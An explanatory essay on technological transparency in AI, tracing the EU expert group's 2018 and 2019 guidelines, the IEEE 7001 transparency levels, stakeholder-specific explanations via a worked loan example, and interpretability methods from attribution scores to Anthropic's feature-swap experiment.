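# Technological transparency in AI: making systems auditable and understandable to people with different expertise

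## What does technological transparency ask of an AI system?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is technologically transparent if outsiders can audit it and people with different expertise can understand it. The term comes from the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), written by the European Commission's 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group held that transparency is key to citizens' trust in AI systems and their developers. It intended the guidelines for AI in general, but added that a system recommending songs raises fewer concerns than one recommending a critical medical treatment.

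### The model and the system around it

An algorithm is a finite series of steps for solving a problem. In conventional software a programmer writes those steps down. In machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, the programmer writes a procedure that extracts rules from examples, and the result is called a model. Take a bank that wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. A very simple model might compute

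score = *a* × income − *b* × debt + *c*

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are the model's parameters. Training compares the model's scores for past loans with what the borrowers went on to do, and adjusts the parameters until the errors are small. With a model like this, anyone who can read the formula can work out how much an extra thousand euros of debt changes an applicant's score.

A neural network learns in the same general way but has far more parameters, often millions or billions, in many connected layers, and no single parameter represents debt. The High-Level Expert Group wrote in its draft that training sets the parameters to values that are hard to relate to what the network does. Small changes in the data can also have dramatic effects. The group gave the example of a network that mistakes a school bus for an ostrich.

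The model is only one part of the bank's lending system, which also includes the data the bank collects on applicants, the software that feeds this data to the model, the cut-off score below which the bank refuses a loan, the loan officer who may overrule the score, and the appeals procedure. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) therefore separates transparency *of* an algorithm from transparency *concerning* it, which covers the organisation that uses it and the rules it works under. The expert group's definition also applies to systems, not only to models.

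### The 2018 definition

Under that definition, AI systems must be "auditable, comprehensible and intelligible by human beings at varying levels of comprehension and expertise".

"Auditable" is the most concrete word in the definition. A system is auditable when an independent examiner can check claims about it against evidence. In a footnote, the group said it meant both an IT audit of the algorithm and a procedural audit of the data supply chain. In the IT audit, an examiner inspects the software and the model and tests how they behave. In the procedural audit, the examiner traces the data back to its source to find out who collected it, from whom, and how it reached the developer.

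A well-known case from recruitment shows why one audit may not be enough. Amazon's experimental tool for scoring job applications favoured men. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted largely of past applications from men. An examiner with access only to the tool could have measured the gap between male and female applicants, but would have needed to see the old applications to explain the gap or judge whether a new batch of data would close it.

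Both audits depend on traceability, which means keeping records that let someone reconstruct how a system was built and how it reached an output. The expert group wanted records of a system's decisions and of the whole process behind them. It noted that an investigator can learn from such records how a decision came about, but not always why. Even then, the records are useful. If the bank's log shows that the software entered an applicant's debt twice, a reviewer can correct the mistake without knowing why the model weighs debt as it does.

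"Comprehensible" and "intelligible" are harder to define, and the group did not say how they differ. Hayes and colleagues offer a more useful distinction between two standards. Something is understandable by the objective standard if an expert can grasp how its parts connect, and by the subjective standard if the person who actually receives the information can do so. A technical report on the bank's model could easily meet the objective standard but not the subjective one. The group's definition requires both, since it refers to people with varying levels of expertise.

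The last phrase is the hardest to interpret. Elsewhere in the draft, the group assigned auditing to internal and external auditors and to regulators, and warned that regulators would first have to develop the necessary tools. It therefore cannot have meant, as the phrase literally says, that people at every level of expertise should be able to audit a system. It wanted laypeople to be able to follow the causality of the decision-making process whenever a system has a significant impact on people's lives. The draft does not make clear whether one explanation has to serve everyone or each audience gets its own.

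The demand that developers explain their systems to laypersons was also ambitious for its time. In the same document, the group conceded that understanding why a neural network behaves as it does was "still an open challenge", so for this large class of systems, developers did not themselves have the explanation the group wanted them to give the public.

### Business-model transparency and explicability

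Besides technological transparency, the group required business-model transparency, which means that people know what a system's developers and deployers intend by it. Despite the name, the definition includes nothing about revenue or pricing.

Hayes and colleagues recount how an algorithm at Target, an American retailer, correctly inferred from a teenage girl's purchases that she was pregnant. The company sent baby coupons to her home, and her father found out. A good explanation of how shopping habits predict pregnancy would have covered the technology, but it would not have told her that Target drew such conclusions about its customers and acted on them, which is what she most needed to know beforehand.

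The group placed both kinds of transparency under a broader principle, explicability, a word it took from AI4People, a European initiative on AI ethics. Three weeks before the draft appeared, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, had compared several existing sets of principles for AI and found that four principles from medical ethics covered most of them: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. They argued that AI needed a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (the answer to how a system works) with accountability (the answer to who is responsible for the way it works).

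The second half of that principle, accountability, is easy to overlook because "explicability" sounds so much like "explainability". Technical explainability is an account of how a model's computation turns an input into an output. A bank could give a flawless account of that kind for a wrongful refusal and still have nobody accountable for it. The expert group blurred the point a little by defining explicability in a footnote as intelligibility plus explainability, but it kept accountability in the main text. Individuals and groups could ask the developer, the deployer or another party in the supply chain for evidence of the baseline parameters and instructions behind an AI decision.

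### What changed in April 2019

The draft was out for comment for six weeks. Smuha (2019), who had coordinated the expert group, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that more than 500 commenters responded and that they contradicted one another on some topics. Some found the tone too negative about AI and others too optimistic. A few critics rejected the premise, including the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch and members of a Swiss research programme on big data, who titled their comment *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*.

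The group presented the final text, the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April 2019. It had cut the ten requirements to seven and the five principles to four, dropping the duty to do good and keeping explicability. Transparency remained a requirement, now with three parts: traceability, explainability and communication. Auditability had moved, and in Smuha's list it now belongs to accountability, together with the reporting of negative impacts, the handling of trade-offs and redress for people a system has harmed.

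PANELFIT, a European research project on the ethics and law of information technology, restates the three parts in more detail. Traceability means documenting the datasets, how people gathered and labelled the data, the algorithms, and the system's decisions. Explainability covers the technical processes and the human decisions around them, such as an organisation's choice of where to use the system. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with a machine and what it can and cannot do, which can include how accurate it is.

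On explainability, the group settled the question it had left open in December. Anyone with a stake in a system that seriously affects people's lives should be able to ask how it reaches its decisions. The answer should be timely and suit that person's expertise, "e.g. layperson, regulator or researcher", which means one system needs several explanations.

The requirement also changed less noticeably, from making the system itself comprehensible in 2018 to having somebody explain it, on request, to a particular listener in 2019. The later version is easier to meet, because a deployer can explain a system reasonably well even if it remains obscure in other respects. For "black box" models, the group accepted that measures such as traceability and auditability might have to replace an explanation. It also acknowledged that making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy. *Building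 Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a European Commission policy paper published the same day, called for explanations only "to the extent possible".

Auditability lost little when it moved from "transparency" to "accountability" in the 2019 guidelines. The Commission called it key to accountability, wanted evaluation reports to be available, and said outside auditors should especially be able to examine applications that affect fundamental rights. But anyone who looks up "transparency" in the guidelines will find only part of what the experts had called technological transparency four months earlier, and has to turn to "accountability" for the rest.

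The final text is more specific than the draft about business-model transparency. The draft referred to intentions, while the final text calls for explanations of how far a system shapes an organisation's decisions, the choices made in its design, and the reasons for deploying it. A bank can explain, for example, whether the score alone determines a decision or is one of several considerations, and someone can check that explanation.

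The group never defined transparency itself. Andrada, Clowes and Smart point this out in *Varieties of Transparency* and doubt that the requirement can help much without a definition, partly because the word has two nearly opposite uses. In AI ethics, people call a system transparent when they can see *into* it. In the philosophy of technology, a tool is transparent when its user sees *through* it and attends only to the task. A navigation app can be transparent in this second sense if a driver follows it without thinking about it, even if the driver has no idea how it picks a route. The guidelines are about seeing into systems, so a product does not meet them just because it is pleasant and effortless to use.

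Neither version was legally binding. The expert group said so in the draft and noted that it was not an official Commission document. The Commission wrote that the final guidelines created no new legal obligations, although existing laws, such as those on safety and data protection, already reflected some of the requirements. It invited companies and public bodies to try the accompanying checklist from June 2019.

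### Transparent about what, to whom and for what purpose

Hayes and colleagues try to supply the definition that the guidelines lack. They argue that transparency is always *of* something (X), *for* an audience (A) and *for* a purpose (P). In their definition, X is transparent when relevant and understandable information about it is available and accessible to A, and is sufficient for P.

In their main example, again a loan, an applicant (A) asks for the reason behind a credit decision (X) in order to contest it (P). The applicant may need only a short account of what counted against the application, perhaps a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the result. A civil society organisation asking whether the same credit-scoring tool is fair would find the reason for one refusal nearly useless. It needs to know about the training data, how the lender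 acts on the scores, and how the scores compare across groups of people. The lender might satisfy either of them and fail the other, so its system can't be called transparent without specifying to whom, about what, and for what purpose.

What is made transparent can vary as much as the audience. Hayes and colleagues borrow a scheme that divides a computer system into levels, from the intention behind it, through the specification, algorithm and program code, down to its execution on a machine. They add the organisation and society as higher levels. Someone who wants to know whether a system's goal is acceptable has to look at the intention, while a bug shows up at a much lower level. Hayes and colleagues do not think any single level is enough to find every ethical problem.

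Each condition on the information can fail separately. If nobody recorded how a decision was made, the information is not available. If a campaign group asks how a tool for predicting reoffending works and the owner of the intellectual property refuses to explain, the information exists but is not accessible. A fact that a company has buried in a footnote to a long report is inaccessible in much the same way. People can also receive information that they cannot understand, or that they understand but that does not answer their question.

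Hayes and colleagues distinguish transparency from openness. Openness is an attitude of the disclosing organisation, while transparency is a state of affairs that can come about against the organisation's will, as when Edward Snowden leaked documents on surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Transparency can also fail to come about when a willing organisation publishes far more than anyone can sort through.

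They also distinguish three sources of opacity: secrecy, the audience's lack of technical knowledge, and the intrinsic complexity of some models, which may defeat even specialists. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and a plainer explanation can help readers without technical training, but neither helps much when a model's own developers cannot understand it.

One weakness of tying transparency to a purpose is that much then depends on who chooses the purpose. If a bank decides that its customers only want reassurance, a reassuring leaflet counts as sufficient information. Hayes and colleagues guard against this by fixing the purpose. Under what they call moral transparency, the audience must be able to explain how the system supports or conflicts with the relevant values and goals. They do not ask for total disclosure, which could expose personal data or trade secrets, but they want organisations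 to document and justify whatever they withhold. They also want at least one body with sufficient powers to have fuller access.

The 2018 definition includes two of this scheme's three parts, an object (the AI system) and an audience (more or less everybody), but it has no purpose. Without one, a developer cannot tell how much a layperson has to understand before the requirement is met.

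## What does each kind of reader need to understand?

### One loan refusal and four readers

Imagine a lender that scores loan applicants with the formula

score = 640 − 30 × missed payments + 5 × years in the current job

and lends to anyone with 600 points or more. One applicant has missed two payments and has spent one year in her job. She scores 640 − 60 + 5 = 585, and the lender refuses her.

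Simple as the model is, at least four people have some business with the refusal, and they do not need the same information.

The engineer who maintains the software needs the formula and exact definitions of its inputs, such as whether a payment two days late counts as missed and whether eleven months is rounded up to a year. With those details, the engineer can recalculate the 585 and tell a bug from a correct result. The formula also shows how the inputs trade off. For example, one missed payment subtracts as many points as six years in the same job would add.

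An auditor first has to know which version of the formula was running that day. If the lender used to deduct only 20 points per missed payment, this applicant would have scored 605 under the old version and got her loan, so the log has to record the version as well as the score. The auditor also needs error rates by group. A lender rarely finds out whether the people it turns away would have repaid, so suppose the auditor tests the formula on loans made before the lender used scores. Among borrowers who repaid in full, it would have refused 8% of those over 30 and 14% of those under 30. Age is not in the formula, but younger people have had less time to build up years in a job. Nobody could calculate these percentages from the formula alone, because they depend on who applies.

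The loan officer can overrule the score, so she needs to know its limits. This score treats a payment missed last month the same as one missed four years ago. It ignores income, and the lender may never have tested it on self-employed people. She also needs to know what counts as a good reason for overruling it, such as a letter from another bank admitting that it recorded a missed payment by mistake. And she needs to know what the score already includes so that she doesn't count the same factor twice, for example by marking this applicant down again for missed payments. PyKale's *System transparency*, a set of teaching notes on machine learning, describes this risk.

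The applicant needs a counterfactual explanation. With one missed payment fewer, she would have scored 615 and got the loan, so if either of the two missed payments on her record is an error, she has grounds to contest the refusal. If both are correct, she can't undo them, and a different counterfactual would help her more with a later application. After three more years in the same job, she would reach exactly 600.

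The model is simple enough that the applicant could work out both counterfactuals from the formula, so the engineer's account gives her part of what she needs. But neither the formula nor the counterfactuals include the 8% and the 14%, and those percentages don't explain why the lender refused her or when the officer should step in. With a large neural network, she couldn't work out the counterfactuals from the engineer's account. Someone would have to run the model again with changed inputs and report the results.

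Giving every reader all the information doesn't solve this either. PyKale warns that irrelevant detail can confuse customers and make them distrustful. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) also warn of information overload, and want explanations that are honest, pitched at the right level, and about the behaviour the user has seen. In a 2025 credit-scoring case, the EU's top court held that giving someone a complex formula does not explain the decision to them.

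### Who can find out what in a real organisation

Developers sometimes serve several kinds of reader well and forget another. Portugal's national employment agency uses a system that rates unemployed people's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high, and job counsellors use the rating when they assign people to retraining or other help. Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, report that the counsellors could see which factors had raised or lowered a person's score, and that agency officials received a bias audit of the whole model. Nobody had considered what the unemployed people might need to know, though someone rated low-risk could have good reason to challenge the rating, because a high rating may lead to more help.

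Bell and colleagues blame developers' tendency to pick an explanation technique first and then look for someone who can use it. They want developers to start by identifying the people concerned, which would at least have included the unemployed. Developers would then settle what those people are trying to do and which question the explanation has to answer, and choose the technique last.

Listing a question does not guarantee that it will be answered. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, went through the questions one by one for an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to introduce. The tool interviews candidates, scores their answers and ranks them. They define a system as transparent to people in a given role if those people can get answers to their legitimate questions, meaning the ones that follow from their rights and duties.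 To get those answers, people need to know how the process works in general and see what happened in the case at hand. In the lending example, the first would be the lender's written procedure and the second the log entry for one applicant.

They compared the municipality's existing procedure with several ways of fitting the tool into it. A few of their verdicts show how the answers changed:

| Role and question | Before the tool | Tool checks only the formal requirements | Tool also scores and ranks, staff draw up the shortlist |
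|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Hiring manager: which candidate should I select? | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Candidate: what would have changed my result, going by the records? | Partly | Partly | No |
| Appeals assessor: did staff follow the set procedure? | No | No | Partly |

In a more automated variant, the tool would drop everyone below a threshold before any staff member looked at them, and recruiters could no longer tell whether those candidates met the criteria. The model would be the same in all these arrangements, so testing the model alone would not reveal the difference.

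In the last row, by contrast, the tool made decisions a little easier to check, because it kept records. Before it was introduced, staff made decisions in informal meetings and kept little beyond personal notes and rough scores, so an assessor hearing an appeal could not check whether they had followed the procedure. Human processes are not transparent by default, and people who assume they are will judge machines too harshly by comparison.

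Brännström and colleagues also found that the tool's provider sometimes passed answers to outsourced human scorers without disclosing this in the tool's interface. This mattered because the AI scored each answer separately, while the human scorers took earlier answers into account. Suppose a candidate is hostile in two answers, then does well in the next sixteen but gets low scores for all sixteen. An assessor who knows that the AI scores answers one at a time can see that something is odd, but can't tell whether the scores came from the AI or an annoyed human. The candidate knows what happened in the interview but probably misunderstands how the scoring works. After the assessment, the municipality began to log its informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates the human scorers had assessed.

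The verdicts are the researchers' own judgments, based on their model of the process, and depend on which questions count as legitimate. Brännström and colleagues also deliberately leave out whether the person who gets an answer would understand it. They argue that a clear explanation is useless unless there is a true answer to explain. That is right, but it covers only half of what the European expert group asked for in 2018.

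### A scale for five audiences

IEEE, an international association of engineers, has tried to cover both halves in a technical standard, which it began developing in 2016 under the name P7001. The paper *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, and Alan Winfield chaired the working group. The standard applies to any system that can make decisions itself in response to some input, with varying degrees of human involvement. This includes care robots, self-driving cars, chatbots and software that recommends loans.

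The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system, or from its designers, to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, meaning neither false nor deceptive, and relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour. The stakeholder must also receive it in a meaningful form and at a suitable level of abstraction. Because the information can come from designers, records of development decisions count too. The draft uses "explainability" to mean the extent to which non-experts have access to a system's internal state and decision-making, which differs from technical explainability.

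The five stakeholder groups are users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group there is a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that is achievable), and each level is a requirement that a system either meets or does not. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions for robots of two of the five scales:

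| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical actions |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
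| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | The designers also supply tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets the three below it. A robot can meet a higher level for users without meeting the lower ones. A manufacturer may supply the interactive guide with or without the manual, and a robot that answers "why" questions need not come with written instructions.

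Levels 3 and 4 for users correspond closely to what the refused loan applicant wants to know, which is why the lender refused her and what would have happened if her record had been different. But she may not count as a user, since the loan officer uses the score, and the five groups don't include a separate one for affected persons. If she belongs to the general public, the levels that Winfield and colleagues describe for that group start with the system identifying itself as a machine and go on to warnings and information about the data it collects. None of that would explain why she didn't get the loan. This gap is much like the one in Portugal, and it is serious for a standard that covers loan software.

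Winfield and colleagues use RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear, to show how an assessment works. The bear connects to the internet, talks with the child through a chatbot, recognises faces with cameras in its eyes, and can shuffle and crawl. An earlier study of its ethical risks found that somebody might trip over it, its batteries might overheat, and somebody might hack into it. The child might become addicted to it or come to believe that it cares for them, and both child and parents might trust it too much. The bear also had no event log, so nobody could have investigated an accident properly. The assessment assumes that the manufacturer has since added one.

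RoboTED then gets levels 1 and 2 for users, because it comes with a manual for parents and an interactive online guide for parents and children. It gets level 1 for the general public, because it announces that it is a robot when someone switches it on or wakes it. It gets level 2 for safety certifiers, who can see its certificate under a toy safety standard and a description of how the manufacturer validated it. It also gets level 2 for accident investigators because of the new log, and for lawyers and expert witnesses because they could obtain the study of ethical risks.

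With a level 2 log, an investigator could establish that the bear crawled towards the stairs after a certain voice command, but would need levels 3 and 4 to find out what its software had decided and why. The users' result is less reassuring than it looks, because no level requires anyone to test whether a child understands that the bear doesn't care for them. The manual warns parents that a child may think it does, but the assessor only checks that the manual and the guide exist. Under the definition, information must be in a form that is meaningful to the stakeholder, whereas the levels only require a document or function to be present, which is much easier to verify.

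A higher level of transparency is not always better, as the second worked example shows. An invented company plans a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes, and uses the scales to decide what to build. It aims for level 4 for lawyers and level 3 for certifiers and investigators, but level 2 for users. The robot will have only a few behaviours, which it signals with lights and sounds, so the company sees no need for it to answer questions. Having to justify omissions is probably one of the more useful parts of the procedure. The lender could do the same, but would struggle to justify not giving applicants a "what if" answer.

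### What a claim of compliance tells the reader

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups. A robot with a user manual would therefore comply even if it had no recording device and provided nothing for certifiers. Winfield and colleagues say that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading, and that results should be reported with the level for each group and the evidence for it. Each group's level is independent of the others, so a buyer cannot infer one from another. Whether a level is sufficient depends on the harm the system could do, and levels that are acceptable for a toy might be reckless for a car. Winfield and colleagues recommend an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels are sufficient.

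Winfield and colleagues set level 1 of the draft at what a well-designed system already offered or could easily add, and deliberately made the higher levels harder. They acknowledge that some levels therefore called for techniques that did not yet exist in a readily usable form, naming the "why" and "what if" functions for non-expert users and the higher levels of verification for systems that learn. Verification means checking that a system does what its specification requires, which is difficult if the system's behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. They argue that an assessment is still worthwhile in such cases because it exposes the gap.

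Language models now let machines readily produce an answer to "why did you do that?", but this does not necessarily meet level 3 in spirit. The definition requires honest information about causes, and Mei and colleagues point out that the reasons a model generates for its own output may be incorrect. An assessor who only checks whether the machine can give an explanation could miss this.

The 2018 definition had left open what transparency is for, and the working group's members sometimes could not foresee why a stakeholder would want it. They also disagreed about whether a plain log is enough or whether the system should put events into context. An explanation is easier to use than a log, but it is an interpretation and may introduce errors.

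IEEE published the standard in March 2022 as IEEE 7001-2021 (IEEE, 2022), and at the end of 2025 still listed it as active, with no newer version. Its scope is still wide. IEEE includes medical recommender systems and chatbots among the systems covered, and economic and psychological harm among the harms. Winfield and colleagues had hoped it would be an umbrella standard for more specific ones, such as for vehicles or healthcare, but the working group had no further projects under way at the end of 2025.

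It is harder to establish how widely companies use the standard. According to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, it complements CertifAIEd, a certification programme covering transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. That gives companies a reason to apply the standard but is not evidence that they have done so, and both of the worked examples from 2021 are fictional. A newer standard, EN ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), is instead a taxonomy that describes items of information about an AI system and how they matter for the aims of different stakeholders.

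### Role, technical expertise and subject expertise

Winfield and colleagues divide their five groups into non-experts (users and the wider public) and experts (everyone else). A hospital doctor who uses a diagnostic system counts as a non-expert. She has spent years studying the diseases it diagnoses but may know almost nothing about machine learning, so neither label describes her well.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) criticizes earlier schemes for classifying people. Some rank them from novice to expert, which leaves no room for someone who is both. Others sort them by role, and one of these has a category of model "consumers" that could include both a doctor and her patient. The doctor must decide what to recommend and the patient whether to go ahead, but they can't use the same explanation because only the doctor has medical training.

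Suresh and colleagues distinguish three kinds of knowledge instead of using a single scale. Formal knowledge is textbook theory, instrumental knowledge is practical skill with tools, and personal knowledge comes from experience and includes a person's values. Each kind can be about machine learning, about the subject of the data, or about the "milieu", their word for the physical and social setting, which makes nine combinations. For example, the loan officer has instrumental knowledge of lending, while the applicant has personal knowledge of her own payments that nobody else in the story has.

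They also separate what people know from what they want to do. If the applicant remembers making one of her "missed" payments on time, she can spot an error that the engineer couldn't, yet most earlier schemes treat finding errors in a model as a job for engineers. The doctor also has some relevant knowledge. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which medical staff drew on their experience with other clinical technology, and so already expected a model's output to be wrong sometimes.

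They tried the scheme on 58 papers about making models understandable. Practical skill in machine learning came up in 23 of them and formal knowledge of the social setting in four. Improving or debugging a model was an aim in 21 papers, contesting a decision in seven, and finding out how a system uses one's data in six. They chose the papers for variety, not at random, so the exact numbers mean little, but the papers clearly lean towards people who build models.

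Suresh and colleagues criticize explanations such as "had your income been $3,000 higher, you would have received the loan" because they put the burden of change on the applicant and leave the lender's rule unquestioned. The advice to stay three more years in the same job has the same defect. If the applicant is 25, the auditor's finding that the formula wrongly refuses 14% of good payers under 30, compared with 8% of older ones, might help her more, because she could base a complaint on it. The four readers need different accounts, but none of them should be limited to their own.

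A scheme for schools shows what can go wrong with fixed tiers. Chaudhry, Cukurova and Luckin (2022), in *A Transparency Index Framework for AI in Education*, developed it partly through interviews with nine educators, five educational technology specialists and four AI practitioners. Its three tiers are ranked by technical background, with AI researchers and practitioners in the first, technology specialists in the second, and teachers and parents in the third. Each tier includes all the information from the one before, so a system counts as transparent to parents only if they have access to the training settings engineers chose as well as plain-language explanations.

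The tiers reflect a real difficulty. Chaudhry and colleagues observe that companies have to invest considerable time and money to make a system clear to people without technical training, and their third tier requires tests with sample users. But the scheme puts teachers and parents in the same tier. A teacher who has marked a pupil's work all year can tell when a prediction about that pupil looks wrong. One practitioner in the interviews recalled teachers asking why a tool had made a particular decision about a student after they noticed something strange. To investigate, a teacher needs to see which pieces of work the prediction was based on. A parent may be more concerned with what the school will do with the prediction and how to object. Chaudhry and colleagues value subject expertise elsewhere in the scheme, where their checklist has developers rate how far domain experts took part in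 collecting the data, but that expertise doesn't affect the tiers.

The three characteristics are worth treating separately. A person's role mostly determines which questions they need answered. Their technical expertise affects how to explain the answer to them, and their subject expertise affects how much of it they can check. A retired statistician who is refused a loan has the same question as any other applicant, but may prefer the formula to a sentence about missed payments. A loan officer with twenty years' experience may never want to see the formula, but may be the first to notice that the score is unfair to seasonal workers, who change jobs every few months. A person's role can also change, as when the loan officer applies for a mortgage.

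However, organisations can't fully tailor explanations to every reader. Suresh and colleagues list seven objectives, such as contesting a decision or complying with regulations. Combined with nine kinds of knowledge, these make 63 combinations, more than any lender will write explanations for. They tested their scheme on published papers, not on people with real decisions to understand, and they admit that "personal knowledge" and "milieu" are broad categories that may need splitting. An organisation has to simplify, and a short list of roles is a sensible place to start. The EU's documentation form for developers of general-purpose models similarly separates what regulators receive from what goes to downstream providers.

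Tiers become a problem when they also limit what their members may see. A lender could prepare the four accounts from the example and let applicants open any of them, withholding only what would expose other people's data or help someone cheat the score. The lender also wouldn't have to guess in advance who cares about what. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, a 2026 survey, took a similarly open approach by asking all 400 participants about the same 13 features, from plain-language explanations to independent audits.

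## How does this differ from explaining a model's inner workings?

### The lender switches to a neural network

The lender in the last example could answer most questions quickly because its model was a one-line formula. Suppose it replaces the formula with a neural network that uses 60 facts about each applicant and has 50,000 parameters. The network predicts repayment slightly better than the formula, and it turns down the same applicant.

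The engineer can still print out every parameter, but nobody can tell from them how much a missed payment counts against an applicant. There may not be a single answer, because the network can count one heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another, depending on the other 59 facts.

The four readers can still get much of what they needed. The log can record the applicant's data, the version of the network and the score. An auditor can run the network on old loans and compare error rates by age group. The lender can find counterfactuals by rerunning the network with changed facts, but this is more work than before because there are 60 facts to vary one at a time and 1,770 pairs. Some combinations are also unrealistic, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years in the same job.

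With the network, the lender loses certainty about untested cases. Anyone could see from the formula that an extra year in the same job always added five points. An auditor can check this in the network for a hundred thousand applicants and still not know whether the next one would lose points by staying. The counterfactuals are similarly limited, because the applicant can learn from them what would have changed her result but not why, and they may be wrong for her neighbour.

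If this lender keeps good logs and lets auditors in, its system is auditable but unexplained. The reverse would be true if the lender had kept the old formula and published it on its website, but deleted each applicant's data after the decision and let no outsider test the software. Everyone could understand the formula, but nobody could check whether the software had used it on the day, or whether a clerk had entered two missed payments as three. The municipal recruiters in the previous section were in much the same position before the interview tool arrived.

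Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes interpretability, transparency and traceability. Interpretability concerns how a model works or how it produced an output. Transparency concerns how people designed, tested and govern the system, and traceability concerns what evidence an investigator needs. The European expert group's concept of technological transparency covers all three, so technical explainability is only one part of it. Explainability also depends partly on the other parts, because nobody can compute an explanation of a past decision if the data behind it are gone.

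### Models simple enough to read

The most direct way to explain a model is to build one that people can read. Before training, the developer limits the model to a simple form, such as a short formula or a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions ending in a result. To explain a decision, someone works through the formula or the tree's questions using the applicant's data.

Mittelstadt describes a demanding version of this, in which one person can follow every step leading to every possible outcome. Human memory limits this version to models with few inputs and simple relations between them. A weaker version requires only that people can understand parts of the model, such as one weight in a formula or one question in a decision tree. A tree with five questions meets both standards, but one with 4,000 meets only the weaker one. The owner of the larger tree may be no more able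 than the owner of a neural network to say what the model does overall.

The main advantage of a readable model is that its explanations come from the same steps as its decisions. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) call such explanations truthful by design. They also say that readable models are usually somewhat less accurate, which is one of the more disputed claims in the field.

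### Estimating each input's influence

If a model is too complex to read, an engineer can study it from outside. In one common method, the engineer makes several thousand copies of a loan applicant's file, each with small changes, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the scores. If missed payments have the largest negative weight in that formula, the lender tells the applicant that they counted most against her.

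The simple formula is a second model that approximates the first. Mittelstadt regards such an approximation as a tool for deriving explanations, not as an explanation itself, and notes that it holds only for a "slice" of the original. The engineer can widen the slice, but only by accepting a more complicated formula or a worse fit.

Other methods divide the result among the inputs, and they can give different answers even when the behaviour is simple. Suppose the network takes off the same 60 points whether an applicant has missed payments, recently moved house, or done both, and the applicant has done both. One method resets each fact to a typical value, one at a time, and measures how far the score rises. The score doesn't rise in either case, because the other fact still takes off the full 60 points, so both facts get an influence of zero. Another method, which uses what game theorists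 call Shapley values, averages the rise from resetting each fact over both possible orders. The score rises by 60 points only when the second fact is reset, so each fact gets 30.

Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions, and an applicant who received only one result would not know that. Gyevnar and colleagues say that different methods applied to the same data can produce very different explanations, and that explanations made after a decision may distort its causes. An explanation can therefore be easy to follow but lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which it describes what actually produced the output. For example, "Your missed payments had no influence" is easy to understand, but it would be unfaithful if those payments had affected the decision.

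It can be hard to tell when an explanation is meaningless. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using the standard analysis of the time, found apparent brain activity that matched the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI research has the same problem. Several popular methods, including measures of input influence, can produce plausible explanations of neural networks whose parameters are still random and which have therefore learned nothing. An auditor could ask the lender to run its explanation method on an untrained copy of its network, and should worry if the results look as convincing as those for the trained one.

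Some clear accounts are meant to justify an action rather than describe the process behind it. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian and reports that this was the lawful and safe thing to do. This gives a reason why stopping was right, which may be true even if the car braked because it mistook the pedestrian for a lorry.

### Tracing computation inside the network

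Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what happens between a network's input and its output. As the network processes a text or a loan application, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers first hoped to find neurons that each stood for one concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

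Researchers try to undo this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. A person or another model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and labels it, for example as "Texas". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards the autoencoder only for reproducing the activations accurately, so the features may not mean anything to a human. A label may also describe something that only tends to accompany what the feature does.

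Šekrst and Geld use an experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to show how researchers can test such an account. The researchers trained a substitute network to imitate Claude Haiku 3.5 using more readable components. They then asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and used the substitute to graph which features contributed to which. A "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". To test the hypothesis that this feature contributed to the answer, the researchers suppressed it in the model itself and put in a feature for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". The swap should not have changed the answer in this way if "Texas" had played no part in it.

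This is better evidence than any earlier method provides, because the test could have failed and did not depend on anybody finding the explanation plausible. However, the features belong to the substitute, which may produce the same outputs as the original model in a different way. Each graph also takes a lot of human effort and covers only one prompt, while people use a commercial model billions of times a day.

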